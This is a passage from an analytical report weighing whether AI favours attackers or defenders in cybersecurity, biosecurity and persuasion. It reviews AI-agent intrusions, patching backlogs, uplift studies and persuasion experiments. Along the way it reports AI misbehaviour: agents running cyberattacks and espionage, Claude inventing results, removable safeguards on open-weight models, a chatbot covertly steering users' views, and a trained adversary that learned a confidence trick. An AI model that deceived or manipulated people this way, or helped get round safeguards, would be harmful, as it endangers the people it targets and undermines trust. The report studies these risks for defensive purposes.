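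Chismon still supports some automation. Under the NCSC's framework, organisations decide what to automate by weighing an action's reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the outcome is and how easily people can reverse it. By these criteria, letting an AI disconnect one suspicious laptop is a modest risk, because a technician can reconnect it in a minute, while letting it rewrite the settings of a hospital's main database is much riskier. Chismon advises organisations to start with harmless tasks, such as having AI summarise intelligence about threats. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which agents will find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to make such actions safe enough to run unsupervised.

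The patching records support the argument because the median repair time stayed at nine days while the workload grew. The laboratory contests also support it, because more than half of the AI defenders' otherwise successful patches failed the requirement that the service keep running.

Some attackers also faced consequences for failure and relied on human approval. The agent used by the attacker Unit 42 described exposed the whole operation, and the spies who used Claude kept people in charge of the main decisions. But an attacker who answers to nobody can approve a step in a few minutes, while a company may have to consult several departments and wait for a quiet weekend. Approving easily reversed repairs faster would remove part of the attacker's lead without handing every decision to a machine.

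### Organisations that nobody had time to attack

Many organisations lack basic defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. A business that followed such a policy could still have been open to the PaperCut attacker for nine days. In the same survey, only 40% of businesses used a second check besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

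In March 2017 the makers of a widely used piece of web software announced a serious flaw. Equifax, a large American credit-reporting company, began patching at once and thought it had finished within days, but its staff had overlooked an old application. Attackers found it in May, and Equifax did not notice them until the end of July. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

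Companies that neglect security may be making a reasonable bet. Imagine a small firm where an attacker has a 2% chance of extorting $10,000, so that an attempt is worth $200 on average. If an attempt takes $500 of a skilled criminal's time, it isn't worth making, and the firm is safe. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $50, the firm becomes a worthwhile target without having changed anything. The paper raises the concern that when many such firms try to improve their security at once, there will not be enough specialists to hire.

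Nearly half of the PaperCut victims' servers belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, which look like weakly defended targets. GreyNoise thinks this mainly reflects who buys PaperCut's software, so it is poor evidence that the attacker was seeking out weak defenders.

AI could also help slower defenders. An automatic inventory would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application, and safer software from large suppliers also reaches small customers. According to the paper, this will probably not be enough, because each company's network is different and adapting new tools to it takes money and staff that these organisations lack.

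### The defender's home ground

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sees a more general advantage for defenders, who can delay and obstruct attackers. CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do if AI reliably takes over tasks that now overwhelm security teams and the teams keep up with newly discovered flaws, but it calls this outcome far from guaranteed. AI will also make networks larger and more complicated, and a company that gives up its manual controls may be unable to keep operating during an attack.

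The two campaigns of 2026 offer some support. Login pages stopped the agent in Unit 42's case, and a web filter blocked the PaperCut attacker at least once. Both defences were in place before the attack and didn't need anyone to react in time. They are therefore better suited to stopping a fast attacker than a team that reads alerts in the morning, although a login page won't stop someone who has found a way around it.

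### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software, before models of similar skill became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month the partners and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

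Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. The table shows what had happened by 22 May to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by human experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

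The number of flaws reported includes some that maintainers asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic said that the project was young and that its count of patches was probably too low. But it also said that several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some programmes for reporting flaws, including curl's, have closed because of the volume of reports from all sources, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

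Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic does not say how many of these flaws were serious, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that checking a stranger's report and agreeing on a fix take longer than writing the fix.

By September the record looked less impressive. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings of all kinds, the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Claude had rated 91.5% of the comparable findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard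 showed 421 flaws patched, which did not match the ledger. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had earlier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the findings after five months. Most of the partners' own repairs, such as Firefox's 271, fall outside this count, and they may matter more because the partners' products run on so many machines. But an unpatched flaw that one AI has found is dangerous if another AI can find it too, and models as skilled as Mythos Preview have since become publicly available.

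A finished patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The PaperCut attacker took less than four hours to use that information to break in. Record patching by software makers therefore protects organisations that install updates quickly but may leave slower ones worse off.

### Whether attacks have increased

In late September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without any comparable rise in cyberattacks. This briefly counted against the expectation that AI would favour attackers straight away. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned in a speech of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). Later that month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

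Martin adds that the agency blames hacking frameworks, which are ready-made programs for directing AI agents, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Security testers originally designed such frameworks for their own work. The NCSC saw Artex more than any other framework. The software-hosting site GitHub has removed it, but The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The count shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies, although it doesn't measure attacks, and some of the panels may belong to researchers or legitimate testers.

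Other reports from November support the same conclusion. Google and Mandiant described a framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)). Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). This success rate is weak evidence about AI attacks in general, because victims are much more likely to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt.

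Counts of all attacks, with or without AI, have risen less clearly. *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point recorded an average of 2,550 attacks a week on each organisation in October, 9% fewer than in September but 32% more than a year before. This need not contradict the NCSC, because AI-assisted attacks could be growing fast but still be a small part of a total made up largely of routine attempts.

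### Attacks that never enter the record

In 2025, 48% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation. Some victims presumably never find out. Kutscher mentions intruders who stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time anyone looks, the traces of the original break-in are gone.

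It is also hard to tell from a victim's logs whether a person or an AI gave the commands. In Unit 42's case the proof came from files that the agent had exposed, and in the espionage case it came from Anthropic's records of what Claude had done. The security company Blackpoint, which also studied the PaperCut campaign, worked from a directory that the attacker had left open. The best-documented AI attacks therefore come mostly from attackers who were careless or whose AI supplier was monitoring them. An attacker who ran an open model on private computers and left no files exposed might appear in the statistics as an ordinary criminal.

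The companies that write these reports have reasons to make the threat look serious. Unit 42's account ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, and Anthropic uses the espionage case to recommend AI for defence. Details that run against a company's interest deserve more trust, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results, or GreyNoise's finding that few break-ins led to full control.

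The attacks missing from the records matter most for judging the quality of attacks. The NCSC's statement that attackers have used no new weaknesses covers only the attacks it knows about, and an AI exploiting a new kind of weakness would be among the hardest attackers to detect.

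## Biology: laboratory studies and the speed of medical countermeasures

Testers can let an AI attack real software on a closed network, but they cannot let one make a biological weapon to see whether it works, so researchers study parts of the task on paper or with harmless materials. They measure what AI knows about viruses, whether its designs work, and how much it helps people who do laboratory work by hand. So far AI has done best on written knowledge and helped least with hands-on laboratory work. The main difficulty for defenders is time, because an epidemic can spread widely in the months it takes to test, make and deliver a new vaccine.

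### Written tests of virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about practical problems in work with viruses. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and test-takers score only if they identify all the true ones. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of being right. Expert virologists score about 22%. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A year later Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in tests by Anthropic.

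AI can also help people without training get such answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants could use several leading models from 2025 on some tasks and only the internet on others. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Researchers call this kind of gain from using AI "uplift". Across all eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds.

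The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Only ten novices took the written tests, and some of the study's participants had tested AI models before. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best results.

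Nearly 90% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. Developers have since tightened access to some models, but that does not restrict open-weight ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds. That figure applies only until someone removes the model's safeguards.

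### Designs that work in a test tube

King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI models trained on genomes to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They first posted their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. The team made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 (about 5%) produced working viruses, according to CAS, which indexes chemical research. A mixture of the new viruses also stopped bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus used as a template, which a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not do.

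Sources disagree about how inventive the AI was. In a critique titled *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the biology blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the model to one trained on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one famous poem, and then given that poem's opening line. *From prompts to genomes* says the viruses show substantial evolutionary novelty, but argues that AI models can now write plausible genetic text much more easily than they can meet all the conditions a living system needs to function. Both views are consistent with the results, since the AI started from a small, well-studied virus that does not infect people, and about 95% of the designs the team made still failed.

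In protein design, too, computers can propose far more than laboratories can check. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 met the required standard. Faster design would have added more untested candidates, so better filtering would have helped more by making each test more useful.

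AI is still weak at deciding what to test. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. These were based on what each laboratory actually did next, so an agent with a better idea could have lost marks. The agents usually understood the earlier results, and tests with one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose well.

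### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest hands-on trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the other had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus.

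| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, from all the results | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the interval for the core tasks runs from a large harm to a gain of more than two and a half times. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the results make a dramatic effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

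Many people had expected AI to help more than it did. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents forecast completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had at most ten participants, too few to establish how much AI helps.

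### Why the tests and the trials disagree

Novices with AI outscored experts on the written tests, but in the laboratory AI did not help more novices finish. This may be because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests they wanted to see the work done. Novices may also not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The VCT avoids both problems because experts wrote its questions.

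Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

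That figure may be too optimistic about novices, because people who planned well were probably also more careful in the lab. Even so, it implies that much of the failure came from work at the computer, where AI is improving fast, rather than at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn against treating inexperience as a security measure.

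The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because it supplied a working laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. Planning a whole project was still difficult in 2026. Anthropic found that participants using Claude Mythos Preview in a virology planning trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, down from 6.6 with an earlier model, but none produced a complete plan.

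Anthropic judges that its later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The company says it is somewhat uncertain about this. An outside review by MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests of expert-level help and to run more evaluations with human participants. Novices are the easiest to recruit for a trial, but someone with a few years of training could spot more of the AI's errors and would have less to learn in the laboratory.

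### Screening orders for DNA

Many people who wanted to make a physical version of a digital design would have to order the DNA. DNA manufacturers check orders against known dangerous sequences, so they can stop an attack long before anyone falls ill. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI had weakened this defence.

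The Microsoft-led team used freely available design software to generate more than 76,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, only in computer simulation. Screening tools, which check for resemblance to known hazards, did not reliably detect the altered versions.

Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how the researchers told the industry privately and spent ten months developing a fix, which they distributed to DNA companies around the world before publishing. Unlike PaperCut's customers, the DNA companies could update their tools before the weakness became widely known. Ten months would be far too slow if someone were already exploiting the flaw.

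After the repairs, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes*. Only some suppliers patched or rebuilt their systems. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the missed versions would work.

The danger from the remaining 3% depends on what a company does after it flags an order. If it only cancels the order, the customer can try again, but if it also investigates the customer and warns other suppliers, the orders it catches help stop the ones it would have missed. Screening may become harder later. *From prompts to genomes* points out that resemblance to known sequences becomes weaker evidence as AI designs move further from nature. Screeners will then need AI to predict what a sequence does.

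### From a genome to an injection

In January 2020 scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine against it 326 days later, on 2 December, and the United States first authorised Moderna's 342 days after publication. Moderna had designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved a day and a half. Nearly all the remaining time went on manufacturing doses, testing them on animals and people, and reviewing the results.

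CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, supports the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus, tested this goal in 2026. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in May. The table gives the times CEPI reports.

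| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Making trial doses of one Bundibugyo vaccine, once the materials had arrived | 2 weeks |
| First volunteers receiving each of the two leading vaccines | 12 and 13 weeks |
| Position 100 days after the emergency declaration | Both vaccines in first-phase trials, neither authorised |

Vaccines of the same type took about twice as long to reach volunteers in the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16. CEPI attributes much of the improvement to earlier work on related viruses and to vaccine "platforms", production methods that developers can adapt to a new virus. The remaining delays had little to do with thinking speed. Laboratories had trouble moving samples across borders, animal-testing capacity was scarce, and only $333 million of the $518 million that African and international health bodies sought for the response had been paid out.

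The wider effort to develop medical countermeasures was already weakening. The *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) from IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the mission, reports falling research funding for most diseases and a critical shortage of treatments. Most products in development had stalled at the first phase of human trials. The secretariat's *Fifth Implementation Report* adds that the closure of major US programmes had disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines.

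Manufacture and delivery then add time. Two doses for everyone alive would take more than 16 months at a billion doses a month. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations outside trials, more than 40% of the world's population had not received a dose.

### If an epidemic doubles every three days

Suppose an outbreak has reached 1,000 cases and doubles every three days. After t days the number of cases is

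N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/3)

It passes a million on day 30 and a billion on day 60. By day 69 it has reached 8.2 billion, roughly the world's population, a month before a vaccine authorised on day 100 would arrive.

No real epidemic would keep growing at that rate. Infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease, they expose the same friends and relatives repeatedly, and frightened people stay at home. Epidemiologists measure spread with R, the average number of people each case infects. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If each case infects others after about five days, doubling every three days means that R is 2^(5/3), or about 3.2. Immunity alone would stop the growth only once about 69% of people were immune, and many would die before then if the disease is often fatal.

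People can lower R much earlier by changing how they live and work. The table starts from the same 1,000 cases and assumes that nothing else slows the growth.

| Cut in transmission | R | Doubling time | Time to reach a million cases | Cases on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3 days | 30 days | Whole population by day 69 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 4 days | 40 days | Whole population by day 92 |
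| 50% | 1.6 | 7.5 days | 75 days | About 10 million |
| 65% | 1.1 | 33 days | 328 days | About 8,000 |
| 75% | 0.8 | None | Never | Falling |

By day 100, the results of a 50% and a 65% cut differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A vaccine therefore cannot be the first line of defence, even if the 100 Days Mission fully succeeds, but it can end an epidemic that other measures have already slowed.

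### Defences that need no knowledge of the pathogen

Masks and clean air work against germs that nobody has identified. A filter removes small particles from a room whether the virus they carry came from nature, a person or a superhuman AI, so greater intelligence gives an attacker little advantage against the filter itself.

In a room where the air mixes evenly, the concentration of infectious particles settles at about

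C = s / (k × V)

where s is the number of particles that an infected person releases per hour, V is the volume of the room, and k is the number of times per hour that clean air replaces the room's air. Raising k from 2 to 8 cuts the concentration to a quarter. That matches the factor of 4 that Vitalik Buterin suggested for air filtering, which would by itself make the epidemic in the table shrink.

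Few places would achieve that much overall. If 60% of transmission happened in buildings with the improved air, total transmission would fall by 45%, and the epidemic would still grow. Masks would then have to cut the remaining transmission by 43% to stop the growth. Respirators, which fit more closely than other masks, can filter out at least 95% of test particles, but they protect less when they leak or when people take them off for hours. Neither measure does much against a disease that spreads by touch, food or insects.

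Early detection gives every other defence more time. If cases double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means responding when there are about 25 times fewer cases. CEPI estimates that the delay between the first case and the first report to the WHO fell from three months in the 2014–16 Ebola outbreak to one month for Covid-19 and less than two weeks for Bundibugyo. Laboratories can also search for unknown pathogens by reading all the genetic material in sewage or patient samples and looking for anything that is becoming more common.

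| Defence | What defenders need to know | When it can begin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Nothing | Before an outbreak | Works only where people have installed it, and mostly for airborne disease |
| Broad genetic monitoring | Nothing | Before an outbreak | Gives a warning but stops no infections |
| Respirators | That the disease spreads through the air | As soon as people have them | Depends on stockpiles and on people wearing them |
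| DNA-order screening | Which sequences are dangerous | Before an attack | May miss unfamiliar designs |
| Tests for one disease | Its genome | After identification | Needs laboratories and supplies |
| Vaccine | Its genome, and what immune response protects people | Months after identification | Needs trials, factories and delivery |

### What AI speeds up for each side

AI can shorten some laboratory work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made one routine procedure 79 times more efficient. That doesn't make a whole project 79 times faster, because cells still take as long to grow and patients as long to respond. Automation can help with some of the handling. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still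 had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. An AI attacking on its own account would also need people to do such work, and would have to deceive or pay them.

Attackers and defenders both have to carry out physical steps, but at different times. An attacker does so before the attack and can fail for two years without the public noticing. Defenders start work on a vaccine after people have fallen ill, and more people die each week it takes. Speed therefore helps defenders more in any one outbreak, while attackers gain more from AI that lowers the skill and money needed to try. If AI halved the time to a vaccine but made five times as many people capable of an attack, each outbreak might be smaller but the total danger greater.

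The attacker's long preparation also helps defenders, because orders for materials and failed experiments can reveal the plan. Defenders can use the same years to do their own slow work. In October 2026 Britain announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). AI could help to design vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, but somebody still has to test them in people, keep factories ready and install air filters. CEPI found that the speed of the response to the Bundibugyo outbreak depended on what was already in place on the first day.

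## Persuasion and deception: experiments on people

An attacker may try to talk someone into running an experiment, approving a payment or switching off an alarm. Researchers can study persuasion fairly directly by randomly assigning volunteers to talk with an AI or a person, then comparing what the volunteers believe or do. These experiments are milder than real deception because researchers may not defraud volunteers or threaten their families, but they can still test part of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has little room to outdo trained people at persuasion.

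### AI against people paid to persuade

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Persuaders earned money when a quiz taker picked the option they had to promote, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Of the 1,242 participants, 354 acted as persuaders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took that role for another 354 quiz takers.

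| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader promoted the right answer | Correct when the persuader promoted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Alone, with no persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Misleading advice from Claude led quiz takers to give about 15 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, nearly twice the drop caused by misleading advice from humans. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than people overall, although it was better at promoting wrong answers.

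*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. But those experiments used models that are now long out of date, and their human persuaders often had little training or reason to try hard.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave the human persuaders a much better chance. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. Top performers in the expert groups could win up to £1,000. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the shift in points, relative to the shift among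 volunteers who chatted about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
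| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The best individual, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among volunteers who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the person's group.

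The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was therefore superhuman in speed, but the experiment did not show that its arguments were better than an expert's. A messaging service could remove some of the AI's advantage by limiting how much an unknown sender can write, but the attacker could then hold thousands of short conversations at once.

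The AI was also better at getting people to act. In a separate test, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, which probably made less use of their experience than speaking would have.

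These results count against a strong version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. But people who change their minds about a policy or give away a few pence are not clearly acting against their own interests. The quiz comes closer, since people who believed a wrong answer lost money, but the amounts were small.

### Facts, false claims and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes an AI persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues, and compared the effects of different models and instructions.

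| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The most persuasive models and instructions produced the most checkable claims, but those claims were less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the best combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

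Lying did not seem to cause the extra persuasion. A model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Fact-checking may therefore be a weak defence, because an attacker can choose true facts that all support one side. Listeners are also poor at spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the other side had made things up.

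Evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when it has personal data about its listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short structured debates with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

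The paper originally reported that the personal data had made a significant difference to GPT-4's performance. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected comparison still favours personal data, but the difference could be due to chance. A criminal who has stolen a person's messages may know about their debts, illnesses and quarrels, which is very different from knowing their age and education. Neither experiment tested that kind of knowledge.

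### Training an AI on human choices

An AI told to be persuasive relies mostly on what it has learned from human writing. An attacker could instead optimise directly against people's reactions, keeping whatever works. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an early demonstration with simple computer games. It had three steps:

1. A neural network learned to imitate human players from the recorded choices of 484 people.
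2. A second AI, the adversary, practised against this imitation and earned a reward each time it chose the option the adversary wanted.
3. The trained adversary faced 157 new people.

In the game, players repeatedly chose one of two squares and sometimes received a smiley face worth a cent. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Even so, players chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time. The adversary placed many of the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw them.

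In another task, people had to press a key for one signal and not press it for a rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, but it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In a third task, people invested money with the adversary over ten rounds. It repaid them generously at first, then less and less, and nothing in the last round, a familiar confidence trick that nobody had programmed into it.

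Dezfouli called the research theoretical in a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency involved. The adversary controlled everything the players saw in a very simple game, whereas a real target can ask a friend or walk away. It also had to be trained against a good imitation of its targets. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm instead steered the imitation of human players to its preferred square only 58% of the time.

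In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues applied the same idea to conversation, training a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how each reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading AI then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the predictor picked one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models but only about 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. An attacker could therefore get a persuasive AI without access to a leading company's model.

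Practising on people is slow and expensive, so an attacker might practise on other AIs instead. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), small models learned by trial and error to persuade another model, and they also became better at persuading models they had not practised on. This does not show whether they would also become better at persuading people.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

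In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic the researchers have chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

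The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a simple vote for or against, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covertly persuasive chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it come up. Those who did mostly saw a brief mention, and the estimated effect on them was only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but more users would probably notice.

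Part of the tenfold difference may come from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and persuasion fades. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

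A persuader who stays in touch can repeat the message before it fades. Suppose each monthly conversation shifts an opinion by s points and a fraction ρ of the total shift survives until the next month. After many months, the shift just after a conversation approaches

s / (1 − ρ)

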